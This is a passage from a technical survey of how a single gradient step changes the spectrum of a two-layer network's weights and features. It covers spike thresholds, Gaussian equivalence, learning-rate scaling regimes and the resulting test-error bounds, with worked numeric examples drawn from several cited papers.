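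Take tanh neurons, for which c₁ ≈ 0.606, and the noiseless target ReLU(⟨x, β⋆⟩), for which c⋆₁ = ½ and E[y²] = ½. Let N = d and η = 5. The threshold is then 1 and the bulk edge is 2, and the formulas shorten to

s₁ = θ₁ + 1/θ₁ and ⟨v₁, β⋆⟩² = (θ₂²/θ₁²) · (1 − 1/θ₁²).

With four samples per dimension, θ₁ = 0.606 · 5 · √(0.25 + 0.125) ≈ 1.85 and s₁ ≈ 1.85 + 0.54 = 2.39. The squared cosine between β̂ and β⋆ is 0.25/0.375 = 0.667. Multiplying it by 1 − 1/3.44 = 0.709 gives a squared overlap of 0.473.

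| Samples per dimension n/d | Strength θ₁ | Spike position s₁ | Squared cosine of β̂ and β⋆ | Squared overlap of v₁ and β⋆ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.62 | 3.00 | 0.333 | 0.285 |
| 4 | 1.85 | 2.39 | 0.667 | 0.473 |
| 40 | 1.55 | 2.20 | 0.952 | 0.557 |
| unlimited | 1.51 | 2.17 | 1 | 0.564 |

As the batch size n grows, the spike moves down towards the bulk and its direction gets closer to β⋆. Sampling noise adds to the length of β̂, so a small batch gives a long β̂ that points mostly in the wrong direction. The height of a spike is therefore a poor measure of how much the network has learned. Label noise has the same effect as a smaller batch. In the example with n = 4d, adding noise of variance ½ to the labels raises the spike from 2.39 to 2.61 and lowers the squared overlap from 0.47 to 0.39. Subtracting the mean from the labels has the opposite effect, because it lowers E[y²] from 0.50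 to 0.34, and the squared overlap rises to 0.50.

Ba and colleagues state that the overlap is greatest when n/d goes to infinity, which agrees with the formula for strong steps but not for steps near the threshold. At η = 3 in the same example, the squared overlap is 0.20 with one sample per dimension and 0.13 with four. Beyond about 9.5 samples per dimension there is no spike, because β̂ is too short to raise θ₁ above 1. The direction of β̂ still improves with every sample, and a larger learning rate would bring the spike back. With N = d and these two functions, more data always improves the overlap once η is above about 4.7.

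Widening the network makes the spike harder to separate from the bulk, because the bulk edge and the threshold both rise with N/d while θ₁ does not depend on N. With n = 4d and η = 5, a network with N = 8d has its spike at 3.84, barely above the bulk edge of 3.83, and the squared overlap has fallen to 0.17. When N exceeds about 12d, the spike disappears into the bulk. But the threshold grows only as the fourth root of N/d, so a network 16 times as wide needs at most twice the learning rate to produce a spike.

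These overlaps describe the matrix as a whole. In the example with n = 4d, with d = N = 1,000, a typical neuron starts with an overlap of about 0.03 with β⋆ by chance, and the step changes this by about 0.05. A typical neuron therefore stays nearly orthogonal to β⋆, and the change shrinks like 1/√N as the network grows. The top singular vector nevertheless has an overlap of 0.69 with β⋆ (the square root of 0.473), because the thousand small shifts all lie along one line, and this overlap does not shrink as the network grows.

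### A spike that carries only noise

When the target has no linear part, β̂ is pure noise, but its strength θ₁ = c₁η√((d/n) · E[y²]) can still exceed the threshold.

For example, the target |⟨x, β⋆⟩| has c⋆₁ = 0 and E[y²] = 1. With the same tanh neurons, N = d, η = 5 and n = 4d, θ₁ = 0.606 · 5 · ½ ≈ 1.51, and a spike appears at 2.17. The ReLU target with unlimited data has the same θ₁, so in the limit the two weight matrices have identical singular values. The leading vector's squared overlap with the target direction is 0.56 for the ReLU target and zero for |⟨x, β⋆⟩|. Random labels of +1 and −1, unrelated to the inputs, would also produce the same spike.

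A larger batch separates the two cases. A spike made of noise shrinks like √(d/n), and in this example it merges with the bulk once there are more than about 9.2 samples per dimension. The spike of the ReLU target settles at 2.17, outside the bulk, because its strength tends to θ₂ ≈ 1.51, which is above the threshold.

### From the weights to the features

The second layer is fitted to the features σ(W₁x), so the spike matters for prediction only if it is still present after the activation function is applied. Ba and colleagues studied the conjugate kernel, the matrix of inner products between the feature vectors of n new samples. In their simulations, one step with constant η produced one isolated eigenvalue in this matrix, and its eigenvector correlated with the labels of the new samples. They conjectured that the eigenvalue and this correlation have the same limits as in the Gaussian equivalent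 model, which replaces the nonlinear features with c₁W₁x plus independent noise.

Wang, Wu and Fan (2024), in *Nonlinear spiked covariance matrices and signal propagation in deep neural networks*, proved the conjecture for a noisy single-index target, assuming that the activation and the link function are smooth and have no Hermite component of degree 0 or 2. In the equivalent model, the covariance of the features is c₁²W₁W₁ᵀ + c²I, where c is again the root mean square of the activation's nonlinear remainder, so the covariance has a spike whenever W₁ has one. The kernel matrix is computed from n new samples, which give only a noisy estimate of this covariance. It therefore has an isolated eigenvalue only if θ₁ exceeds (N/d)^¼ and the resulting spike in the covariance is strong enough to show up in a sample of size n.

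The condition on the activation rules out a different uninformative spike. Wang and colleagues cite Benigni and Péché's result that when the activation is not odd, the kernel matrix can have isolated eigenvalues at random initialization, whatever the labels are.

The theorem also covers any fixed number of gradient steps at constant rates, which together act like one step whose rate is the sum of theirs. Each step changes the network's output by only about 1/√N, so the residuals remain nearly equal to the labels and every step adds nearly the same matrix. Wang and colleagues tested their formula with d = 2,048, N = 1,024 and a rate of 0.2 per step, averaging over 10 runs. Above the threshold, the alignment between the leading eigenvector and the labels grew with the number of steps and the sample size, as predicted.

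### Why prediction stays linear

Ba and colleagues proved in their Theorem 5 that Gaussian equivalence still holds for the test error after W is trained. The theorem assumes an odd activation and a single-index target with mean zero and a linear part. W is trained for any fixed number of steps at constant η, and the second layer is then fit on new data as before. In the proportional limit, the test error is still that of the linear substitute, which is now c₁Wₜx + cζ with the trained first layer Wₜ.

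Hu and Lu's proof for random features relied on W being random. Extending it to trained weights requires the neurons to remain nearly perpendicular to one another and to β⋆, with inner products of at most about 1/√d up to logarithms. Constant-rate steps preserve this because each neuron moves by only about 1/√N. The proof then replaces the nonlinear features with their Gaussian substitutes one training sample at a time. Each replacement changes the minimum of the regression objective by at most about N^(−3/2) up to logarithms, so all n replacements change it by at most about 1/√N. The argument also requires that no single regression coefficient becomes large, which Ba and colleagues had to prove separately for the trained weights.

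Fact 6 draws the consequence. A prediction made from c₁Wₜx + cζ is linear in x plus noise. If b is its slope along β⋆, its test error is at least

(c⋆₁ − b)² + the mean square of the nonlinear part of f⋆.

Training can bring b closer to c⋆₁, but the features cannot reduce the second term, which is the lower bound already given for random features. For the ReLU target, it is about 27 per cent of the variance. So the spike points in the right direction in input space, but the network can use it only to fit a linear function along that direction.

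### How much the step gains

Within that limit, the step does reduce test error, as long as c₁ and c⋆₁ are both non-zero. Theorem 7 of Ba and colleagues shows that the reduction converges to a fixed number δ, which depends on η, the ridge penalty, the ratios n/d and N/d, and the Hermite coefficients. Computing δ requires solving two polynomial equations in two unknowns. δ is positive for every sample size proportional to d, however small the ratio, and the network's activation doesn't have to match the target's link function.

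Unlike the spike, the gain has no threshold. The first layer's response to the target direction is W₁β⋆ = W₀β⋆ + θ₂a, where the two terms have squared lengths N/d and θ₂². They are nearly perpendicular, so the squared length of the response rises from N/d to N/d + θ₂² for any η above zero, even when no singular value leaves the bulk. Smaller regression coefficients then produce the same slope along β⋆, so the ridge penalty shrinks that slope less.

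The proof splits the test error into a variance, which comes from the label noise in the regression data, and a bias, which comes from fitting the target imperfectly. The step does not change the variance in the limit, because the variance averages over all feature directions and the step substantially alters only one. The reduction in test error comes entirely from the bias, which depends on how the features respond to β⋆ in particular.

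When n/d goes to infinity, the gain δ increases with η (Proposition 8), so with plenty of data a larger constant rate is always better. When N/d goes to infinity, δ goes to zero (Proposition 9). Ba and colleagues suggest that a very wide random features model already does well on the linear part, which leaves little to improve. The response to β⋆ is consistent with this. In the example with η = 5, θ₂² is 2.3, so the step more than triples the squared response when N = d but raises it by only 14 per cent when N = 16d.

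To test the theory, Ba and colleagues ran networks with d = 512, averaged the test error over 50 runs, and compared it with the asymptotic formulas.

| Network and target | Fixed settings | Result |
|---|---|---|
| tanh neurons, SoftPlus target (a smooth version of ReLU) | N = 2d, penalty 10⁻⁴, noise with standard deviation 0.25 | Error falls further with a larger η |
| tanh neurons, ReLU target | n = 5d, penalty 10⁻², noise with standard deviation 0.1 | Gain is clearest when the network is not too wide |
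| ReLU neurons, tanh target | N = 2d, η = 0.2, penalty 10⁻³, 50 steps | Error follows the Gaussian prediction in the early steps |

The theorem assumes an odd activation, so it does not cover the ReLU runs, though Ba and colleagues expect that some extra work could remove this assumption.

The theorem also requires the number of steps to stay fixed while n, d and N grow. Ba and colleagues tested longer training in a further experiment with ReLU neurons, a ReLU target, d = 512, N = 1,024 and η = 0.1. The fitted network first aligned with the linear part of the target. After about 30 steps it also began to learn the nonlinear part, and from then on the measured test error was lower than the Gaussian formula predicted. The learning rates of those 30 steps add up to 3, about a tenth of √N, so in a network of this size the linear regime ends well before the neurons have moved by their own length.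 A single step with a sufficiently large learning rate also breaks the equivalence, and Moniri and colleagues name this failure as the main obstacle to analysing larger steps.

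## One step at a growing learning rate: several spikes in the features

Moniri and colleagues overcame this obstacle by writing the trained features as the untrained features plus a few rank-one matrices. They let the learning rate grow as η = nᵅ with α between 0 and ½. This is the growing rate from the first section, because n and N are proportional. In this range the change to W still has one dominant direction, but the change to the features can have several, and the network can learn some of the nonlinear part of the target.

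### One direction in the weights, several in the features

The weight change is ηc₁aβ̂ᵀ + ηB, and the operator norm of B is at most about 1/√N, up to logarithmic factors. For any α below ½, ηB is therefore still negligible compared with W₀, and the weights change along the single direction β̂.

However, the second layer receives σ(W₁x), and applying a function to each entry of a matrix can raise its rank. Take the rank-one matrix with rows (1, 2) and (2, 4), and apply t + t² to each entry. The new rows are (2, 6) and (6, 20), which are not multiples of each other, so the rank is two. Squaring alone would keep the rank at one, because (uᵢvⱼ)² = uᵢ²vⱼ² is again an outer product. Applying t + t² gives a sum of two different outer products, and a polynomial of degree ℓ with no constant term can give a sum of as many as ℓ.

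The same thing happens in the network. For a new input xᵢ, let pᵢ = ⟨β̂, xᵢ⟩ be its projection on the label-correlation vector. The step shifts the number that enters neuron j by s = ηc₁aⱼpᵢ. Before the step that number was nearly a standard Gaussian z, and a shift of s changes the neuron's average output to

E[σ(z + s)] = c₀ + c₁s + c₂s² + c₃s³ + …

where the cₖ are the Hermite coefficients of the activation. The k-th term is cₖ(c₁η)ᵏ · pᵢᵏ · aⱼᵏ, a product of one factor for the sample and one for the neuron, so it forms a rank-one matrix. All of these matrices depend on the input through the same projection p. The extra directions lie in feature space and correspond to the powers p, p², p³ and so on, while the network still looks at only one direction of the input.

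### Counting the spikes

A power of p produces a spike only if its rank-one matrix has a larger operator norm than the matrix of untrained features. The untrained feature matrix is n × N with entries of order 1, but its operator norm is only of order √n. The operator norm of a rank-one matrix equals its Frobenius norm, so entries of typical size ε give a norm of about ε√(nN), which is of order εn. The rank-one matrix therefore has the larger norm when ε is much larger than 1/√n.

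The shift s has size η/√N, or nᵅ⁻¹ᐟ² up to constants, so the entries of the k-th term have size n to the power k(α − ½). This exceeds 1/√n when k(α − ½) > −½, which rearranges to

α > (k − 1)/(2k).

| Power of p | Spike appears for α above | η at this threshold, n = 1,000 | η at this threshold, n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 5.6 | 32 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 10 | 100 |
| 4 | 3/8 | 13 | 178 |

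There is one spike for α below 1/4, two between 1/4 and 1/3, and three between 1/3 and 3/8. The thresholds approach 1/2, so the number of spikes grows without limit as α approaches 1/2. At a constant learning rate, the p² term has norm of order 1, while the untrained features have norm of order √n, which is why the second layer could use only the linear term.

The shift also changes how each neuron's output fluctuates around its average. These changes have nearly random signs, like the untrained features, but they are only about η/√n times as large, so they disappear in the limit.

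### The two theorems

Let F₀ and F be the n by N feature matrices of the new sample before and after the step. Theorem 3.1 of Moniri and colleagues covers every α strictly between (ℓ − 1)/(2ℓ) and ℓ/(2ℓ + 2), and gives

F = F₀ + Σₖ₌₁ˡ cₖ(c₁η)ᵏ · pᵏ(aᵏ)ᵀ + Δ,

where the sum runs from k = 1 to ℓ, the powers of the vectors p and a apply entry by entry, and the operator norm of Δ divided by √n tends to zero. The theorem assumes the proportional limit, Gaussian inputs, a Lipschitz single-index target with mean zero, and an activation with mean zero, c₁ ≠ 0 and bounded derivatives. The rows of W₀ are uniform on the unit sphere, which simplifies the proof. The revised version of 2025 corrects a small mistake in the proof and keeps the statement.

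By Theorem 3.2, the leading ℓ left singular vectors of F, which correspond to the spikes and have one entry per sample, span the same space as p, p², …, pˡ in the limit. A regression on F can therefore fit any combination of these powers, in addition to the linear functions that a regression on the untrained features can already fit.

The count of ℓ spikes requires c₁, …, c_ℓ to be non-zero, which fails for tanh from ℓ = 2 and for ReLU from ℓ = 3. Tanh is odd, so its c₂ is zero and it produces no p² spike. ReLU equals t/2 + |t|/2, so its odd coefficients above the first are zero and it produces no p³ spike. A ReLU network therefore still has two spikes when α passes 1/3, and gains its third, from p⁴, at 3/8. For this reason, Moniri and colleagues switched from ReLU to tanh neurons for a test with a cubic target. Shifting the ReLU to max(t − ½, 0) makes its first four coefficients non-zero.

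### Replacing the trained features in the error formulas

Gaussian equivalence fails for F, so the method used for random features cannot give the errors of ridge regression on F. Moniri and colleagues instead prove, in Theorems 4.1 and 4.2, that replacing F with F₀ plus the spikes leaves the training and test errors unchanged in the limit.

The training loss with all regression coefficients set to zero is the mean square of the labels. The penalty on the best coefficients cannot exceed this value, so their length stays bounded. Dropping Δ then changes the vector of n predictions by much less than √n in length. The residual vector has length of order √n, so the average squared error changes by an amount that tends to zero.

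To compare the test errors, the proof adds a small multiple of the test error to the training objective and shows that the new objective has the same minimum for both feature matrices. If the two test errors had different limits, these minima would differ for some multiple. The theorem assumes that both limits exist.

After the replacement, the only large random matrix left is F₀, and Gaussian equivalence does hold for it. The ℓ spikes change F₀F₀ᵀ by a matrix of rank at most 2ℓ, so the change in the loss depends on a 2 by 2 matrix for one spike and a 4 by 4 matrix for two.

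### What one and two spikes learn

The formulas are easiest to read in terms of ρ, the cosine between β̂ and β⋆. As before, ρ² = c⋆₁² / (c⋆₁² + (d/n) · E[y²]).

The training loss here is the average squared error on the regression sample plus the ridge penalty. Before the gradient step, it tends to

τ₁c⋆₁² + τ₂(E[y²] − c⋆₁²),

where τ₁ and τ₂ are numbers between 0 and 1 that depend on the ridge penalty, the activation and the ratios of n, d and N. The first term is the loss left over from the linear part of the target, and the second is the loss from its nonlinear part and the label noise. Corollary 4.4 of Moniri and colleagues, rewritten in this notation, gives the reduction in loss:

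- With one spike, the loss falls by ρ² · τ₁c⋆₁².
- With two spikes, it falls by a further ⅔ρ⁴ · τ₂ · 2c⋆₂², where 2c⋆₂² is the mean square of the quadratic part of the target.

So the first spike removes a share ρ² of the loss left over from the linear part and does not affect the nonlinear part. The second removes a share ⅔ρ⁴ of the loss from the quadratic part. The table below gives these shares for a target with c⋆₁ = 1 and E[y²] = 2.

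| Samples per dimension in the gradient step | Share of linear loss removed | Share of quadratic loss removed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 7% |
| 3.3 | 62% | 26% |
| 10 | 83% | 46% |
| 100 | 98% | 64% |
| unlimited | 100% | 67% |

The quadratic share depends on ρ⁴ because errors in β̂ matter more at higher degrees. If two standard Gaussians u and v have correlation ρ, the average of Hₖ(u)Hₖ(v) is k!ρᵏ, and the reduction in loss depends on the square of this average.

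The factor ⅔ arises because the target's quadratic part is a multiple of t² − 1, while the spike contains p², whose mean is not zero. The regression cannot subtract this mean, because the untrained features have mean zero and there is no intercept. The best multiple of t² explains two thirds of the mean square of t² − 1, so a third of the loss from the quadratic part remains even with unlimited data. An intercept would let the regression remove it.

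By Theorem 4.5, the test error depends on the target in the same way. One spike reduces it by Γ₁ρ²c⋆₁², and a second spike adds Γ₂ρ⁴c⋆₂² to the reduction, where Γ₁ and Γ₂ do not depend on the target. For more than two spikes, Moniri and colleagues give a formula for the training loss only.

### Error falls in steps

Neither formula contains α or η, so the limiting error is constant within each range of α. It can change only when α crosses a threshold and a new power of p becomes available. When a spike is much larger than √n, the regression can fit the labels along it with coefficients that tend to zero, so the ridge penalty on that direction already vanishes in the limit. Making the spike larger therefore doesn't reduce the limiting error further.

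The error plotted against α is thus a staircase with possible drops at 0, 1/4, 1/3, 3/8 and so on. For a target with a linear and a quadratic part, ReLU neurons would give drops in the training loss at 0 and 1/4, and a smaller one at 3/8. The drop at 3/8 comes from the new power p⁴, and it is smaller because t² and t⁴ together explain 11/15 of the mean square of t² − 1, compared with 2/3 for t² alone. Each later even power adds a still smaller drop. Moniri and colleagues compare this to results on longer training, in which networks learn the low-degree parts of a target first and the error stays flat for long periods between drops.

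### The simulations

Moniri and colleagues tested the theory with ReLU neurons (with the mean subtracted), n = 1,000, N = 500, d = 300 and a ridge penalty of 0.01. In the first experiment, the target was H₁ + H₂ of the projection on β⋆, with label noise of variance 0.5, and the learning rate was n⁰·²⁹ ≈ 7.4, inside the range for two spikes. F had two isolated spikes in its singular values, and their left singular vectors lined up with p and p².

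The second experiment compared two targets:

| | Target | Label noise | E[y²] |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting 1 | H₁ | variance 1 | 2 |
| Setting 2 | H₁ + H₂/√2 | none | 2 |

Both settings have the same c⋆₁ and E[y²], so ρ² is 0.625 in each, and the first spike should help equally. Only the second target has a quadratic part for the second spike to fit. As α rose from 0 to 1/4, the training and test errors fell in both settings. Between 1/4 and 1/3, the errors of the two settings separated, as the theory predicts.

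The match is only qualitative at this size. In theory, the error drops at α = 0 and then stays flat up to 1/4, but the measured errors fell throughout that range. The rank-one terms are also far from their limiting sizes. With the numbers of the first experiment, the p term has a norm of about 2.65√n and the p² term about 0.75√n, although in the theorem both are much larger than √n. The ratio of the p² term to √n grows only as n⁰·⁰⁸, so doubling it would take about 5,800 times as many samples, with d and N growing in proportion. The bound on the error in the singular vectors shrinks at the same rate. Moniri and colleagues acknowledge that convergence can be slow.

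Finite size also blurs the thresholds. At n = 1,000, the range for two spikes runs from η = 5.6 to η = 10, but a rate of 7.4 can also be written as 2n⁰·¹⁹, which belongs to the range for one spike. The exponents are therefore meaningful only for a sequence of growing networks.

In the 2024 conference version, Moniri and colleagues also trained on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits that meets none of the theorem's data assumptions. Spikes again appeared after one step, and a large learning rate could lower the error of a network with 1,000 neurons. These results support the general picture but do not test the thresholds.

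### Targets with no linear part

Every gain in the formulas contains a power of ρ, which is zero when c⋆₁ is zero, so the step then leaves the limiting loss unchanged. This happens for the target |⟨x, β⋆⟩|, even though about 88 per cent of its variance is quadratic and a ReLU network with α between 1/4 and 1/3 has a p² spike that seems suited to the quadratic part. The spikes still appear, but β̂ is pure noise, as it was at a constant rate.

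A weak linear part is nearly as bad. With 3.3 samples per dimension and E[y²] = 2, reducing c⋆₁ from 1 to 0.1 lowers the share of the quadratic loss that training removes from 26 per cent to about 0.02 per cent. The network has to find β⋆ through the linear part before it can learn anything nonlinear along that direction. Moniri and Hassani count this requirement and the restriction to one direction among the basic limits of one-step training, and they relax the requirement by taking a second step on the same data.

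### At the thresholds

Theorem 3.1 excludes the values α = (ℓ − 1)/(2ℓ), where the newest rank-one term has the same order of magnitude as F₀. Moniri and colleagues left these cases open. The first, α = 0, is a constant learning rate, for which Ba and colleagues and Wang and colleagues had found that a spike appears only if the constant is large enough.

Work on simpler matrices suggests that the later thresholds behave in the same way. *Spectral Phase Transitions in Non-Linear Wigner Spiked Models* (Guionnet, Ko and colleagues, 2023) adds a rank-one signal to an N × N symmetric random matrix and applies a nonlinear function to each entry. The critical signal strength grows as N to the power (k − 1)/(2k), where k is the lowest power of the signal that remains after the function is applied. At that scale the matrix behaves like a linear spiked matrix with the signal raised to the power k,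 and its leading eigenvalue undergoes a Baik–Ben Arous–Péché-type transition. *Signal-Plus-Noise Decomposition of Nonlinear Spiked Random Matrix Models* (Moniri and Hassani, 2024) also reports sharp transitions at critical strengths for a signal that grows as nᵅ. Neither result applies directly to the network, because the entries of F₀ are not independent.

The other open case is α = ½, the largest useful rate, where the features can no longer be written as F₀ plus a fixed number of spikes.

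## One step at the largest useful learning rate: beating fixed-feature models

At α = ½ the learning rate is η = h√N, where h stays fixed as N grows. Let mⱼ = √N·aⱼ be the second-layer weight of neuron j, rescaled to have a standard Gaussian distribution. The rank-one part of the first step moves neuron j by h·c₁·mⱼ·β̂, and the length of this move no longer shrinks as the network grows.

In the earlier ReLU network with d = 1,000 and n = N = 2,000, setting h = 3 moves a neuron with mⱼ = 1 by 0.97 along β̂, compared with its starting length of about 1. The remainder B moves it another 0.62 in a direction specific to that neuron. The neuron's cosine with β⋆ rises from about 0.03 to 0.49. At constant learning rates, only the top singular vector of W lines up with the target direction, but here individual neurons do too.

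### Why √N is the ceiling

On a new input x, let u = ⟨β̂, x⟩/‖β̂‖ be the projection on the direction of β̂, which is a standard Gaussian number. After the step, neuron j receives

⟨wⱼ, x⟩ + κⱼu, with κⱼ = h·c₁·‖β̂‖·mⱼ.

The first term comes from the neuron's random initialization and the second from the gradient step, and both are of order 1. If η grew like N⁰·⁶ instead, κⱼ would grow like N⁰·¹ and the second term would come to dominate. A tanh neuron would then output almost exactly +1 or −1, depending on the sign of κⱼu. In the limit, all N features would depend on the input only through the sign of u.

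Yang and Hu found the same scale by classifying the ways to set up a wide network. Each layer has a prefactor on its weights and an initial weight size, the whole network has one learning rate, and all of these are powers of the width. Some choices make the inputs to the neurons blow up during training, and others leave the network's function unchanged. Among the rest, the maximal update parameterization lets every layer change as much as it can without a blow-up. *Training Integrable Parameterizations of Deep Neural Networks in the Infinite-Width Limit* (2021) defines *maximal* to mean that a larger prefactor on any layer would make the neurons' inputs, or the changes in their outputs, diverge.

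For one hidden layer, this parameterization is equivalent to the mean-field scaling with a learning rate proportional to N. This agrees with η = h√N, because the gradient of the loss is G/√N up to sign, so the learning rate applied to that gradient is hN. Yang and Hu's version has a learning rate that does not depend on the width, because they write the first layer as W = √N·w and train w. The gradient with respect to w has one factor of √N, and converting the change in w to a change in W adds another, which gives the factor of N.

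They also checked the scaling on ReLU networks with two hidden layers, trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs. Under PyTorch's default scaling, the largest learning rate that still worked fell in proportion to 1/width, and a rate that small gives a kernel method in the infinite-width limit. Under the maximal update parameterization, the largest working rate stayed constant as width grew. *Tensor Programs VI* (2023) adds the qualification that the parameterization controls how features grow with width when depth is fixed.

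Yang and Hu keep the input dimension fixed while the width grows, so finding the test errors when n, d and N are proportional requires a different argument.

### Many multiples of one direction

Gaussian equivalence fails at this learning rate because the neurons are no longer nearly perpendicular to one another. Ba and colleagues therefore had no exact formula for the test error, and instead proved an upper bound on it by constructing a good set of second-layer weights.

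Pick a number m and keep only the neurons whose multiplier mⱼ lies within N⁻ʳ of m, for some r between 0 and ½. This group still has about N¹⁻ʳ members, so it grows without bound even as the window shrinks. Give all its members the same second-layer weight, set all the other weights to zero, and the network outputs the group's average. The members share the same shift κu but have independent random starts, so the starts average out. What remains is a function of u alone,

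S(u) = E[σ(κu + z)], with κ = m·h·c₁·c⋆₁ and z a standard Gaussian.

This is the activation function, stretched by κ and smoothed by Gaussian noise. The group's average is therefore a nonlinear function of the projection on the target direction, which random features cannot produce in the proportional limit. Let τ⋆ be the smallest mean squared difference between S and the link function g over all values of κ.

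Three approximations separate the group's average from S(⟨x, β⋆⟩). The first drops the remainder B, at a cost of order d/n, and the second replaces β̂ by its expected value c⋆₁β⋆, again at a cost of order d/n. The third replaces an average over a finite group by an expectation, and its cost vanishes as the group grows. Lemma 10 of Ba and colleagues combines them: for some choice of the second layer, the test error is at most

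τ⋆ + C·(√τ⋆ · √(d/n) + d/n).

The learning rate does not appear in τ⋆ because, whatever h is, infinitely many Gaussian numbers include some arbitrarily close to the multiplier that gives the best κ, m = κ/(h·c₁·c⋆₁).

Ridge regression searches over all second layers, including the one in this construction. Theorem 11 shows that its error is at most the same expression with 10τ⋆ in place of τ⋆, once n/d exceeds some constant. The ridge penalty has to shrink with n, but more slowly than 1/n. Ba and colleagues did not try to improve the factor 10. If the mean square of the nonlinear part of the target is larger than 10τ⋆, the trained network beats every fixed-feature model from the first section for large enough n/d.

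### The error function, where the match is exact

Let both the activation and the link be the error function, erf(t) = 2·P(Z ≤ √2·t) − 1, where Z is a standard Gaussian. Dividing by √2 inside the probability gives erf(t) = 2·P(Z/√2 ≤ t) − 1. Now smooth it by adding an independent Gaussian z to the argument:

E[erf(κu + z)] = 2·P(Z/√2 − z ≤ κu) − 1.

The variable Z/√2 − z is Gaussian with variance ½ + 1 = 3/2, so the right-hand side is erf(κu/√3). Smoothing an error function only stretches it, so choosing κ = √3 recovers erf(u). Then S = g, τ⋆ = 0, and the test error is of order d/n (Corollary 12). Fixed-feature models cannot reach a test error below 0.040 for this target, about 9 per cent of its variance, however large n/d is.

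The number of neurons with the right multiplier depends strongly on h. For erf, c₁ = c⋆₁ ≈ 0.65, so κ = √3 requires m·h ≈ 4.08. With h = 2, the neurons need m near 2.04, and about 40 neurons in a layer of 2,000 have a multiplier at least that large. With h = 1, they need m near 4.08, which only about one neuron in 44,000 exceeds. The claim that any h will do therefore holds only in the limit. At realistic widths the construction needs a learning rate of several times √N, although a regression that combines neurons with many different multipliers may work with a smaller rate.

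Ba and colleagues also computed τ⋆ for other pairs. The last column adds the limit for fixed features.

| Neurons | Target | Best κ | τ⋆ | Limit for fixed features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| erf | erf | √3 | 0 | 0.040 |
| tanh | tanh | 1.6 | 0.0003 | 0.027 |
| SoftPlus | SoftPlus | 0.96 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| ReLU | SoftPlus | 0.94 | 0.09 | 0.02 |

For tanh, the theorem guarantees an error near 0.003 when n/d is large, about a ninth of the limit. For the two SoftPlus targets, τ⋆ is above the limit, so the bound establishes no advantage. The theorem also assumes a bounded activation, and SoftPlus is unbounded. The step may still succeed for SoftPlus, since the bound uses only a single group of neurons. Still, Ba and colleagues expect that learning a good representation usually takes more than one step, even for a single-index target.

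### Random features plus a spike

To compute the exact error, Cui and colleagues simplify the network after the step to a random matrix plus one spike. They start every second-layer weight at 1/√N, so all multipliers equal 1 and every neuron shifts by the same vector. They use an odd activation, with n₀ samples for the gradient step and n new ones for the ridge regression.

The step has two parts. The rank-one part is the spike. As the rows of the remainder are nearly perpendicular, Cui and colleagues treat it as a second random start added to the first. This changes only the length of the random part. The trained first layer then depends on three numbers, which in the notation used here are:

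- s² = 1 + h² · (d/n₀) · E[r′²] · E[y²], the squared length of each row of the random part;
- κ = h·c₁·‖β̂‖, the strength of the spike;
- ρ, the cosine between β̂ and β⋆, as before.

In one run, Cui and colleagues used tanh neurons, a tanh target, d = N = 2,000, h = 2.5 and n₀ = 2.5d, for which the formulas give s² ≈ 1.10, κ ≈ 1.10 and ρ ≈ 0.84. They plotted the network's average output against the projection on β⋆. Without the gradient step, the curve was a straight line, the best linear approximation of tanh, and with the step it followed tanh closely.

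The model's weak point is that the remainder could have structure that a random matrix lacks. In *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Spectrum of Learned Features*, Dandi, Pesce and colleagues (2024) showed when this matters. If n₀ grows at least as fast as d¹⁺ᵋ for some ε > 0, the remainder vanishes in operator norm and so does the noise in β̂, so W₁ is W₀ plus a spike along β⋆ itself. If n₀ is proportional to d, the remainder has more variance in some directions than in others, and the model is only an approximation. It seems to be a good one, because Cui and colleagues simulated the original network with n₀ proportional to d and found test errors close to the predicted curves.

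### Gaussian equivalence for a fixed value of u

With the spike in place the features are not linear in x plus noise. But if u is held fixed, every neuron sees the same constant shift κu, and the rest of its input comes from a random weight vector, as before the step. The function t ↦ σ(t + κu) is then just another activation function, to which the usual replacement applies:

σ(⟨wⱼ, x⟩ + κu) → μ₀(u) + μ₁(u)·⟨wⱼ, x⟩ + μ₂(u)·ζⱼ,

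where the ζⱼ are independent standard Gaussians. The coefficients are the Hermite coefficients of the shifted activation,

μ₀(u) = E[σ(z + κu)] and μ₁(u) = E[z·σ(z + κu)]/s²,

with z Gaussian of variance s², and μ₂(u) makes the total variance come out right. For κ = 0 the three are constants and the ordinary Gaussian equivalence returns. Researchers call the version with coefficients that depend on u conditional Gaussian equivalence. *How Two-Layer Neural Networks Learn, One (Giant) Step at a Time* contains the proof that ridge regression on the true features and on these substitutes has the same test error in the proportional limit, and Cui and colleagues worked out the coefficients.

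Wen and colleagues use the same conditioning, on the target's own direction, in their correction for untrained random features. In their simplest example, a ridge regression on all quadratic polynomials of x fits the target (u² − 1)/√2, where u is now the projection of x on the target's direction. The fitted output is a multiple of that target plus Gaussian noise. A purely Gaussian substitute has the right mean and variance but the wrong shape, because u² − 1 is skewed. Squared error depends only on means and variances, so the substitution doesn't change it, but it can change a classification loss.

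### The exact error

The substitutes turn the regression into a problem with a handful of unknown numbers. Split the target's projection as ⟨x, β⋆⟩ = ρu + √(1 − ρ²)·y, where y is a standard Gaussian independent of u. The test error of Cui and colleagues is then

E[(g(ρu + √(1 − ρ²)·y) − b₀μ₀(u) − (b₁u + b₂y)·μ₁(u))²] + E[v₁μ₁(u)² + v₂μ₂(u)²].

The first expectation measures how well the network fits the target in the two directions that matter. The second is the variance from the other directions of the input, through v₁, and from the noise terms ζⱼ, through v₂. b₀, b₁, b₂, v₁ and v₂ depend on the ridge penalty and the ratios of n, d and N, and solve a system of thirteen coupled equations. Cui and colleagues derived the system with the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that usually gives correct answers but is not rigorous.

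They compared the result with trained networks at d = 2,000, with tanh neurons and either a tanh or a sine target. For the sine target, the error limit for fixed features is 0.064. The random features model stayed well above that limit, while networks given one gradient step went below it, and larger n₀/d gave lower errors. In further simulations on the simplified model, a spike of strength κ = 0.2 was enough for a sizeable improvement over random features.

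The formula also shows what one step cannot learn. Suppose n₀/d is very large, so that ρ = 1. With the best ridge penalty, the error lies between two numbers:

- at most the smallest value of E[(g(u) − b₀μ₀(u))²] over b₀;
- at least the smallest value of E[(g(u) − b₀μ₀(u) − b₁u·μ₁(u))²] over b₀ and b₁.

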